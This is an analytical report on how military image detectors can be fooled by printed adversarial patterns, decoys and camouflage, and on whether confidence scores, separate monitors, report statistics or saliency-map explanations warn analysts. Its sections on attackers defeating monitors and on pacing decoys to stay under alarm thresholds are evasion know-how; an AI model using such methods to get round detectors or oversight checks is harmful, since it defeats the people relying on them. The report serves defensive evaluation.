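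That is a drop in the score, not the share of cars missed. If a launcher normally scores 0.91 and the threshold is 0.6, a fall to about a third of its normal score would leave it at 0.31, and the software would drop the report. A fall to 75% would leave it at 0.68, and the analyst would still see it. The figures are averages over many frames, so the score will have fallen further in some frames than in others.

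Their caption for the outdoor results credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these may be that study's measurements rather than new ones. If so, a tally of successful outdoor tests that includes both papers would count the same results twice.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It uses computer-generated pictures of a city, seen from 19 to 63 metres, and limits its patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. It also tests an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles, which shows how much of the loss in detection comes from putting anything at all on the roof.

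Against four detectors, an ordinary decal accounted for most of the effect of a computed pattern. The computed patterns made the detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found before, and the ordinary decal made them miss 1% to 5%. The computation never added more than 2.6 percentage points. A physical test used one printed pattern on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photos that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the pattern.

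The pattern failed in all 21 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% if each pair is an independent trial. The 21 photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if those count as the independent trials, the rate could be as high as 35%. Shrestha and colleagues say that their test is no evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

| Test | Detector and height | On screen | Printed and photographed |
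|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three detectors; Jeep filmed from up to 400 ft (120 m) | Detection fell to nearly zero | Some effect at low heights, none above about 100 ft (30 m) |
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3; cars seen from about 40 m and 60 m | Mean average precision fell from 56% to 4–11%; with random patterns, to 20–40% | Average score fell to 20–75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Four detectors; simulated city from 19–63 m | 3–7% of vehicles lost; with an ordinary decal, 1–5% | No successes in 21 pairs, using model vehicles |

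The attack's success depended heavily on the software. Shrestha and colleagues also attacked programs that mark a vehicle's shape pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. The attack made one program lose 77% of the vehicles, compared with 17% for the ordinary decal, but made another lose under 2%. An agency therefore cannot tell from someone else's test whether its own model is vulnerable.

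### Why the patterns weaken between screen and sky

The main cause is resolution. Shrestha and colleagues designed their patterns for pictures in which each pixel covered about 6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide was about 36 pixels across. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about seven pixels across, and most of its design would blur into a few patches of colour. Even within the patterns' range, a pattern's success rate against one of the outlining programs fell from 69% below 30 metres to under 4% above 50 metres. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work from long range, which would restrict it to targets that rarely move.

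Height alone is a poor guide to whether a pattern will work, because a better lens has the same effect as flying lower. This may be why the sheets in Woo and Lee's results still worked at 60 metres while the RAND patterns failed above 30. For the same reason, buying a sharper camera could make a useless pattern work again. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the detector on the same image at several sizes, since a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them.

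The same outlining program lost 29% of vehicles when the camera was almost directly overhead, but none when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

Someone who prints a pattern has to choose it before knowing what picture the enemy will take. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens the deception, using 24 pictures taken from nearly overhead. A printable pattern computed separately for each picture defeated the outlining program all 24 times. A single printable pattern that had to serve every vehicle and every height defeated it in 42% of the same pictures. An intruder who could alter each image in transit might hope for the first result, and would not be limited to printable patterns.

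The printer's colours were about 46% less vivid than researchers usually assume, but patterns limited to those colours did better than brighter ones against some programs and worse against others. Losing fine detail and having to look like a normal marking seem to have weakened the patterns more. In one comparison, a pattern without any of these limits defeated the program 4.2% of the time, and one that met all of them did so 0.1% of the time.

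The best placement also differed between digital and outdoor tests. Woo and Lee's strips around the car lowered the score most on screen, but the sheet on the roof generally did better than the strips outdoors. They think this is because the strips depend on a precise position relative to the car, which is easily disturbed by small errors and changes of view, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

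Video gives the detector more chances to find a target. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, the detector would identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which favors the detector, because a pattern that hides a truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The argument still has some force for a truck that turns corners and drives through shadow, but it doesn't apply to an agency that gets one satellite picture a day.

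### How crude measures compare

These tests included ordinary decals and random patterns only for comparison, but the results are the nearest thing to a public measurement of what cheap covering does. In Woo and Lee's screen test, a random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and the computed one cut it to 6%. A pattern that nobody had optimised therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall for the roof, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed design. Their explanation fits the strips beside the car better, where random patterns left the detector at 40%.

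By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found that ordinary decals had little effect on their detectors. They had trained the detectors on pictures of the same simulated city, so the rest of the scene was familiar, and the decal may also have covered less of the vehicle. Cheap covering probably harms a detector most when it is already working on unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with radar. They trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, then simulated a metal reflector one foot wide on top of each vehicle. The reflector appears as a bright spot in the image. Mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its precision returned to 56%. They also thought reflectors were a poor way to hide vehicles, because a bright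 spot attracts attention and might lead the other side to send a camera.

They also tested software that identifies speakers from recordings. It was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% on recordings with computed interference, 56% with plain static and 32% when they slightly lowered the recording quality. The comparison is unfair to the computed interference, which was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. Even so, an opponent using plain static would have fooled the software more often than one using the computed interference.

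Cheap physical measures are therefore the more immediate threat to a detector that looks down from a distance. Laying tyres on a wing or painting a truck requires no knowledge of the enemy's model, and the changes are large enough to show up in a blurred picture. These measures work best when they are new, when they are used on rare targets with few images for retraining, and when nobody looks at pictures in which the detector found nothing. But people can usually see them, so an army that inspects a sample of those pictures and retrains quickly can probably remove most of the advantage, as the RAND team did with the reflectors.

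Computed patterns threaten a distant detector much less than their results on screen suggest. In the launcher example, if the owner put decals on all 50 launchers and they worked as well as in the worst result for any of the four detectors Shrestha and colleagues tested, the detector would miss about three of the 45 launchers it normally finds. Ordinary decals alone would cause two of those misses. The danger is greater when the images come from a low-flying drone or a sharper camera, when the target is a fixed site with a large roof, or when an intruder can alter images before they reach the model.

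There is no such estimate for decoys. These vision tests all measured how well a target could hide, and Zhang and colleagues left decoys to later work. Yet decoys make up much of the deception equipment that armies in Ukraine and China are using and buying. The launcher example assumed that the detector would report 80% of the decoys as launchers, but none of the tests shows whether the real figure for a good decoy is nearer 20% or 95%. If there were 100 decoys and the detector found its usual 45 real launchers, its precision would be 54% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher one.

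## Does a deceived detector give any warning?

If an agency knew on which days an opponent had deceived its detector, it could set aside the reports from those days and use the rest. Signs of trouble could appear in the detector's own scores, in a separate program that checks for strange or altered images, or in statistics on many reports taken together, although a common complaint about opaque models is that they fail silently, giving users no sign of an error.

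### The Air Force test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and said that it was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own confidence was 90%.

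Nobody was trying to fool the program, and Simpson blamed the training data. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from his account which change caused the low score.

The program's confidence gave no warning, but checking a few of its reports against the truth would have. If someone checks five reports from a program that is right 25% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at most two are correct. A program that was right 90% of the time would get two or fewer correct less than once in 100 tries. The testers could make this check because they knew where the missiles were, but an agency watching another country's launchers usually doesn't know that.

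### Why the score can stay high on a strange image

In its last step, a typical detector turns a total of the evidence for and against a target into a score. If *z* is the total, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2.3 gives 0.91 and 5 gives 0.99. Every image produces a total, even an image unlike anything in training. The formula has no separate term for unfamiliarity, so an unfamiliar image gets a lower score only if its total happens to be lower.

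A deceived detector often gives no warning. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that meant nothing to people but that a leading image classifier labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a program that reads handwritten digits, which chose a digit with 91% confidence.

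Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that this tendency is built into one common type of model. Such a model divides all possible inputs into regions, and within each region its totals follow a straight-line formula. If someone multiplies every number in an image by larger and larger amounts, the image eventually stays in one region. From then on the totals change at a constant rate, and the model's confidence in one answer almost always approaches 100%. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't predict the score of any particular decoy, but it does explain why an image can be strange without lowering the model's confidence.

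Unlike the digit reader, which had to choose some digit, a detector learns to leave most of a picture unreported. It can therefore ignore strange objects, but it does not always do so. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, found that detectors trained to reject everything except certain objects still reported unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence.

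An agency can use past images to adjust a detector's confidence scores so that reports scored 0.91 are right 91% of the time. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that such adjustments became less reliable the more the images were distorted. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models remained more reliable.

If an opponent hides a launcher with a pattern that pushes its score below the threshold, the analyst receives nothing. He could look through the patches that score just below the threshold, but most would be sheds and bare ground. In the launcher example, moving from the baseline threshold to the loose one adds four launchers and 57 false alarms.

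### Why a decoy can outscore a launcher

The detector's score measures how closely an object resembles the launchers in the training images, not whether it can fire a missile. The enemy parks his real launcher under a net or against a wall, where shadow breaks up its outline, but puts the decoy in the open because he wants it photographed. The decoy may therefore resemble the training images more closely than the real launcher does.

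Even a program simple enough for anyone to understand can score a decoy higher than a real launcher. Suppose a template matcher stores a launcher's outline as 100 points, counts how many of them fall on an edge in the picture, and reports a launcher if at least 75 do. A real launcher with a net over its cab matches 80 points, and an inflatable one on bare concrete matches 97. The program reports both as launchers and ranks the fake higher.

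Suppose that 20% of the real launchers in the earlier example and 50% of the 100 decoys score above 0.95. About 61 reports then score above 0.95: 10 launchers, 50 decoys and perhaps one ordinary false alarm. Only 16% of these reports are correct, compared with 31% of all the reports that month. An analyst who is short of time and starts with the highest scores is therefore starting with reports that are less likely to be correct than the rest. Raising the threshold would not help him either.

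A crude decoy will score lower than the real thing, so a higher threshold will remove many of the fakes. But the analyst has to know which kind of decoy he faces before he can decide how far to trust a high score.

### A separate monitor

A monitor is a program that examines the images going into a detector and flags any that look unfamiliar or altered. The detector represents each image as a list of numbers, and many monitors store the lists for the training images and flag a new image if its list is far from the nearest of them. Others run the detector again on slightly blurred or shrunken copies of the image and flag it if the score changes sharply, because patterns computed to fool the detector often do not survive these changes. Some compare the detector's explanations, but a deceiver may be able to manipulate those too.

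Monitors can work well on images that are clearly unlike the ones a network was trained on. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set the alarm so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures. In one test, flagging pictures with low confidence scores missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while using an adjusted version of the score missed 4.3%. The pictures were small photographs of everyday things, and telling one such collection from another is much easier than telling a decoy from a launcher.

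Unfamiliar pictures are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used two similar collections of small photographs that showed different kinds of object. Given one picture from each, the best earlier method picked out the unfamiliar one 85% of the time. A model first trained on a much larger collection did so more than 96% of the time. Better models can therefore make better monitors, but a decoy builder deliberately copies a familiar object, so a monitor would probably do worse against decoys than these results suggest.

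The similarity between decoys and launchers in the images also limits what any monitor can do. Suppose the best possible program, shown equal numbers of reported launchers and reported decoys, could tell which is which with accuracy *A*. A monitor that flags a share *c* of the decoys and a share *f* of the launchers could do the same job, by calling everything it flags a decoy. Its accuracy would be (*c* + 1 − *f*) / 2, which cannot exceed *A*. So

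*c* ≤ *f* + 2*A* − 1.

The table applies this limit to the month in which the detector reports 45 launchers, 19 ordinary false alarms and 80 decoys. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of the launchers and 5% of the ordinary false alarms.

| Best possible accuracy at telling decoys from launchers | Most decoys a monitor could catch | Reports flagged, out of 144 | Precision of the unflagged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
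| 50% (no better than guessing) | 5% | 7 | 31% |
| 60% | 25% | 23 | 35% |
| 70% | 45% | 39 | 41% |
| 90% | 85% | 71 | 59% |

Even when the images differ enough for 70% accuracy, the best monitor raises precision only from 31% to 41%. But it now flags 39 reports a month instead of the usual three or so. The analyst still can't tell which reports are false, but he has strong grounds to suspect a problem with the group as a whole. Even the monitor in the 60% row, which does little for precision, flags 16% of reports instead of the usual 5%.

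These are ceilings. A monitor whose builders have never seen the opponent's decoys may do much worse.

A monitor that examines only reports cannot help with launchers that the detector misses, so the agency may want to run it on all 1,000 sites. Suppose that 25 sites hold camouflaged launchers, and that the monitor flags 45% of those sites and 5% of the others. It would flag about 60 sites, of which 11 hold a camouflaged launcher. Searching those sites would find more camouflaged launchers than searching 60 sites at random, but the monitor would still flag 50 sites every month if nobody used camouflage.

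### When the attacker knows about the monitor

An opponent who knows how the monitor works can try to fool it and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published methods for detecting images altered to fool a model. They defeated all ten by tailoring their changes to the method. The hardest to defeat measured how much the model's answer varied when parts of the model were randomly switched off, and defeating it required larger changes to the images.

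*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. Suppose that whenever an attacker changes an image by up to some amount *d*, either the model still answers correctly or its monitor raises an alarm. Suppose also that the monitor never flags an untouched image. Now take an image that an attacker has changed by up to *d*/2, and search all the images within *d*/2 of it for one that the monitor accepts.

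The search must succeed because the untouched original is among those images. Any image it finds is within *d* of the original and is one the monitor has accepted, so the model's answer on it must be correct. A reliable monitor would therefore also provide a way to classify altered images correctly, for changes of up to half of *d*. Researchers have struggled for years to build models that can do that, so a claim to have a reliable monitor deserves as much doubt as a claim to have such a model. The search would take far too long to run, so the proof gives no practical defence.

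Both results concern attackers who change an image's pixel values directly. In Carlini and Wagner's hardest tests, the attackers also know exactly how the monitor works. Someone painting a truck has much less control and may not know that a monitor exists. The blur that weakens printed patterns may also make it harder for them to get past a monitor. An agency has good reason to keep its monitor secret, but a decoy that closely copies a launcher can pass a secret monitor even if its builder knows nothing about the monitor.

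### What many reports show together

A program can also track how many reports arrive, where they come from and how high they score. In the launcher example, the detector makes 64 reports in an ordinary month. If the launchers and the other sites stay the same and only the detector's errors vary, the count has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about five. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound at 79 reports and would almost never sound by accident. The opponent who puts out 100 decoys raises the count to 144 and sets off the alarm.

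A careful opponent would use fewer than about 18 decoys, because 18 would raise the expected count to the alarm threshold. Precision would then stay above 57%. Real monthly counts vary more than this, because launchers move and cloud hides some sites. If the standard deviation were 15, he could use up to about 56 decoys before the expected count reached the threshold, and precision could fall to 41%.

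An analyst also cannot tell from the alarm what has changed. Eighty extra reports could come from 100 decoys or from about 89 real launchers that have just arrived, perhaps because a war is about to start. An agency that treated the increase as proof of deception could fail to warn of a real attack, and treating it as proof of an attack might lead the agency to do what the deceiver wanted.

A more patient deceiver can keep the total number of reports the same. Suppose he camouflages 25 launchers, so that the detector reports only 30 of his 50, and adds 19 decoys, of which it reports 15. With the usual 19 false alarms, the month still has 64 reports, but precision has fallen from 70% to 47%. A careful analyst might notice that 15 sites have stopped producing reports while 15 new ones have started. But if each decoy stands on the pad that a launcher has just left, most of the reports will come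 from the same places as before.

The enemy can also make changes gradually, as the Germans are said to have done with their jamming in 1942, so that each month looks much like the last.

The scores may still reveal the deception, because good decoys can score unusually high. In the earlier example, about 11 reports score above 0.95 in an ordinary month, and 61 do when the enemy uses decoys. An analyst who saw the reports one at a time would find each of the 61 unusually convincing, but plotting all the scores would show that there were too many high ones. The analyst could then have a few of those reports checked more closely, perhaps with another sensor.

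### Snow and jungle

Accidental changes are usually easier to notice than deceptions. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, did so about 60% of the time. On a snowy day Maven's rate could fall to 30%. Its training data emphasised deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, and its success rate dropped in other environments.

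*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, describes a similar drop. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also did poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson wrote the Bloomberg article too, so the two accounts of the snow are not independent.

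A success rate does not show whether users had any warning that the detector was failing. If Maven's confidence scores also fell in snow, users could have noticed the problem. If the scores did not fall, the reports could have misled them. Maven would normally find 30 of 50 tanks but only 15 in snow, so a commander comparing the two days might think that half the tanks had left.

Snow gives a warning that doesn't depend on the model, because anyone can check the weather. An agency can measure the detector's accuracy in snow separately and label its reports accordingly. A monitor for unfamiliar images should also do well in snow, which changes the whole picture, but it may miss a decoy that looks like a familiar object in a familiar scene. An opponent could put out decoys during a snowfall, when the monitor is already flagging nearly every image and its users can attribute the flags to the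 snow.

### The Chinese ship

A warning also has to reach whoever makes the decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes an episode from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began preparing to intercept it.

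According to an account summarized in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

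CNN based the story on anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. No account mentions deception, so this appears to have been an ordinary error. The software was a chatbot reading documents, so the case is not evidence of how an image detector's scores behave.

The case does bear on how a warning can disappear. A reader might have doubted a chatbot's answer, but the second use of AI made it look like a normal report. A visible label like the one the NGA puts on machine-generated products might have prompted questions earlier. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the government's systems, the government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI. Statistics would not have helped, because this was a single report about a single ship. The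 error came to light because people asked what the report was based on.

An opponent could try to cause such an error on purpose. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) uses the ship as an example of the risk of mixing military data with commercial and open sources. Anyone can publish false information in an open source, including a false statement about a ship's cargo.

### Silence and opacity

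A detector can fail without warning even when its owner can see how it reached its answer, so replacing an opaque detector with a readable one would not remove this kind of error. The template matcher's owner can see that 97 of the 100 points matched, which gives him no reason to doubt the result, just as the interpreters had sound reasons for calling the Soviet bunkers research sites.

An alarm can also work on an opaque model. The monitors that caught most of the foreign photographs used scores from neural networks that nobody could interpret. Counting reports requires no access to the model, so even a partner who receives only the NGA's detections could do it.

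Opacity matters more once an alarm has sounded. When the template matcher fails on a new kind of truck, an engineer can see which points did not match and work out whether snow, paint or a different vehicle is responsible. A monitor that compares long lists of numbers may report only that an image is unfamiliar, with a score of 0.97. The analyst then has a second unexplained score, and its track record, like the detector's, comes from months when the enemy may not have been attempting deception.

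## Do explanations help people notice manipulated detections?

An analyst who suspects that a report is wrong can check the explanation, if the system gives one. How much it helps depends on whether the enemy has fooled only the model, fooled both the model and the analyst, or hidden the target so well that the detector reports nothing.

Researchers have tested explanations on many people, but mostly with photographs of animals and everyday objects. Each experiment's relevance to launchers depends on which of those situations it resembles.

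### What an explanation could add

Suppose the enemy puts a computed pattern on the roof of a fuel truck, and the detector reports "launcher, 0.91". The analyst opens the picture, sees a fuel truck with a strange pattern on it, and rejects the report. A saliency map that marked the pattern would save her a few seconds and help engineers find the fault, but she could reject the report without it. She could also do so if an intruder altered the image too slightly for anyone to see, because the picture would still show a fuel truck.

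Suppose the enemy puts out a good inflatable launcher, and the detector reports it. The saliency map marks the long tube, the similar images are real launchers, and the written reason mentions a canister that the analyst can see. These accurate reasons make the wrong answer more convincing, as with the Soviet bunkers.

A map can mislead in this way even if it is normally useful. Suppose that it marks the tube in 95% of the reports on real launchers and 95% of the reports on decoys. In ordinary false alarms it usually marks concrete or shadow, and it marks something tube-like in only 30% of them. The launcher example then gives these precisions:

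| | All reports | Reports whose map marks a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Month without decoys | 70% (45 of 64) | 88% (43 of 48) |
| Month with 100 decoys | 31% (45 of 144) | 34% (43 of 124) |

In a month without decoys, an analyst who checks the maps can discard most false alarms. But if she learns from such months that a detection is a real launcher 88% of the time when the map highlights the tube, her estimate will be 54 percentage points too high once decoys appear. If she had no maps and relied on the old 70% figure, her estimate would be 39 points too high.

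Finally, suppose he hides a real launcher under a net and the launcher's score falls below the threshold, so there is no report to explain. The analyst might recognise the launcher if she saw the picture, but nothing prompts her to look. The software could compute a saliency map for any site she chose, but she would have to choose from 1,000 sites.

### Manipulated photographs of birds and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a trick that fools only the model. They showed 320 ordinary people photographs, each with a network's label and score, and asked whether the label was right. About half judged photographs of animals, household objects and other things, and the rest judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed.

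The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and had mislabelled another third without any interference. The researchers had manipulated the remaining third to make the network mislabel them, changing each pixel by at most about 6% of the brightness range. They assumed that changes this small would not affect people's judgement, and they did not tell participants which photographs they had altered.

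Some participants saw only the label and score. Others also saw either a saliency map, made by one of two methods, or the three training photographs from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the new photograph. A last group saw a heatmap from a separate program, which highlighted whatever object stood out in the picture without using the network.

People who saw only the score rejected about 71% of the wrong labels on manipulated everyday photographs. Those shown similar examples rejected 75%, and those shown saliency maps rejected 70% or 75%, depending on the method. For manipulated photographs of dogs, the paper's averages imply that people who saw only the score rejected about 68% of the wrong labels. Those shown saliency maps rejected 65% or 59%, depending on the method, and those shown similar examples rejected 58%.

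The likely reason is that similar examples help only people who can see the difference. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, people could see from three photographs of lorikeets that the bird lacked their blue and orange pattern. When it confused two breeds of dog, the examples came from a breed that looked almost identical to the right one. An analyst comparing a good decoy with three real launchers is in much the same position as the people looking at dogs, except that the decoy was designed to be mistaken for a launcher.

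The results for dogs that the researchers had not manipulated show that the explanations did harm by making people more willing to agree with the network without making them better at telling when it was right. With similar examples, people accepted 80% of the correct labels instead of 75%, but they also accepted 67% of the wrong ones instead of 58%. When the network was wrong and had a score of at least 0.8, people with only the score accepted 74% of its labels, while people with explanations that described the network accepted between 80% and 85%.

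This readiness to agree can look like an improvement. Half the labels on the experiment's unaltered photographs were wrong, but the network normally labels most dogs correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their results to match the normal mix, people shown similar examples were right 82.9% of the time, more often than with any other aid and more often than the network alone (81.1%). An agency that chose its explanations by testing them on unaltered images would have picked similar examples, which would have made its analysts about ten points worse at catching the manipulated dogs.

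Across all the everyday photographs, people who saw the heatmap that did not depend on the network were right 72% of the time, compared with 73% and 74% for the two groups who saw real saliency maps. On photographs of dogs, they did better than either of those groups. People therefore seem to have learned little useful about the network from the real maps.

The team repeated the test on everyday photographs with 11 researchers in machine learning. The six who saw similar examples were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw saliency maps. On the manipulated photographs the scores were 73% and 70%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The participants were experts in neural networks, so their results don't show how an experienced photo interpreter would do.

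All of this assumes that the picture shows what was really there. If an opponent replaces it with a generated one, the analyst may not be able to tell by looking. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality fake faces. In *DF26* (2026), a test with video clips, people labeled 25.2% of the clips from one generator as fake, and 24.0% of the genuine clips. A generated satellite image of that quality would work like a good decoy, and a saliency map of the launcher in it would reassure the analyst in the same way.

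### Predicting the model's mistakes

Saliency maps did better when researchers asked people to predict a network's answer. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, gave 160 participants 89 photographs with two possible labels for each, and asked which label the network had chosen. Some were naturally misleading photographs, meaning unaltered ones that the network mislabelled with high confidence. For these, participants chose between the true label and the network's wrong one, such as "accordion" and "breastplate".

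Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would classify a photograph as they did. The coefficients in the paper imply that a typical participant predicted the network's wrong answer on about 26% of the misleading photographs. Saliency maps raised this to 49%, similar examples to 35%, and the two together to 47%. The paper puts the gain from maps at about four times the gain from examples, but its coefficients imply a little over twice. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so even with the best explanation people could not reliably predict these mistakes.

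The explanations also made people worse at predicting the network when it was right. Their accuracy on those photographs fell from 97% to 95% with maps and to 88% with examples. Maps increase total correct predictions only if more than about 10% of the pictures are misleading, and examples only if nearly half are. An agency might still accept a few extra doubts about good reports to catch one bad one, but its analysts would have to spend time on those doubts.

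Folke and colleagues think the maps helped because they showed that the network was focusing on strange features of the misleading photographs. A good decoy would not give this clue, because the detector would be focusing on the tube, as it should. Pilot work in their follow-up, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), found no clear difference between the network's mistakes on misleading photographs and those on standard ones. That makes it doubtful that maps are especially good at exposing misleading images, though they may still help with mistakes in general.

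The examples were also unusually informative, because the researchers chose them with a procedure that searched for pictures likely to lead a learner to the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. An analyst already has the detector's answer in the report and needs to know whether it is right. People can get better at predicting a network's answer without getting better at judging whether it is correct.

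### Objects that the network misses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) is relevant to hidden targets because it included cases where a network missed the animal in a photograph. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12.

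People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without. Across all conditions, they predicted correctly for 79% of the objects that the network correctly recognised, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be right two thirds of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. The study was not designed to compare kinds of error, so the exact gap between false alarms and misses may not mean much.

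When the model missed an object, the saliency maps usually highlighted very little. Alqaraawi and colleagues explain that a map shows which evidence supported a label but cannot show which evidence was absent. If a net covers the launcher's tube, a person might say, "I can't see the tube, but something long is under there." A saliency map of the same patch would be nearly blank, as it would be for an empty field.

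Parts of the animal, such as ears and legs, also made up 84% of the features that participants with maps said the network relied on, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Participants with maps mentioned the background, lighting and contrast less often, though these can also affect the network. A map might therefore distract an analyst from snow or haze, which covers the whole picture and does not show up as a bright patch.

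### An explanation that gives away the answer

Perhaps better maps would help more. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people with machine learning experience. Participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a train or bus. One network had learned from wrongly labelled examples and mostly detected cars. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer.

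Besides two ordinary kinds of saliency map, the researchers drew an "oracle" map by simple rules. When choosing between networks, anyone who had worked out the rules could always tell the correct answer from the map's pattern. Participants without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had the oracle map available throughout. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about six people in each group, the true effect could lie anywhere from about five points worse to 21 points better, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

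One ordinary kind of map may have made people less accurate. People who had it throughout chose correctly only 48.9% of the time, but the fall narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, which the researchers had made stricter to account for their many comparisons. In the blurring task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring did not change the network's "no vehicle" answers, compared with only three of the 24 people with ordinary maps. Some of the others with maps described patterns in colour or viewing angle instead, so they may have been looking too closely at the maps to see something simple.

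### Why the results differ

Explanations have helped much more in factories. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which heatmaps raised product inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and sound products) from 88.6% to 96.3%. The inspectors found 93% of the defects instead of 82%, and worked just as fast. It follows that they also wrongly rejected under 1% of sound products instead of about 5%.

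| Test | What people had to decide | No explanation | Saliency maps | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inspection, in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Is the product faulty? | 89% | 96% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, manipulated everyday photographs | Is the label right? | 71% | 70–75% | 75% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, manipulated dogs | Is the label right? | 68% | 59–65% | 58% |
| Folke and colleagues, misleading photographs | Which label did the network choose? | 26% | 49% | 35% |
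| Folke and colleagues, correctly labelled photographs | Which label did the network choose? | 97% | 95% | 88% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Will the network recognise the animal? | 55% | 61% | All participants saw them |
| Im and colleagues | Which network is more likely to be right? | 68% | 49–80%; oracle 72–76% | – |

Explanations seem to help when people can recognise the right answer once they know where to look. An inspector knows what a broken connector looks like, so a heatmap saves her from searching a large board for it. Most people can tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater when they see the two together, but they can't do this with similar breeds of dog. With the dogs, they take the explanation as a reason to agree with the model.

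If the detector has mistaken a concrete pad or a fuel truck for a launcher, an analyst is like the inspector, and a saliency map should help her. If it has reported a good decoy, she is like the people with the dogs. Her training may let her see differences that untrained people would miss, but a decoy builder can also study what trained analysts look for.

The experiments used types of network from the mid-2010s, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The results about people should stay relevant longer, because a newer network does not make it easier for people to tell two breeds of dog apart. But newer networks make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain may be harder to notice, like those with the dogs rather than those with the birds.

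### Written reasons

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in text and can explain their answers. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had to judge such answers without seeing the picture. The study was designed with blind users in mind, but an intelligence partner who receives a written report without the image has the same problem.

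In one example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph was taken at noon. It explains that there is a clock on the building and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its highest. This sounds like good reasoning, but the model misread the shadows and never gave the time on the clock.

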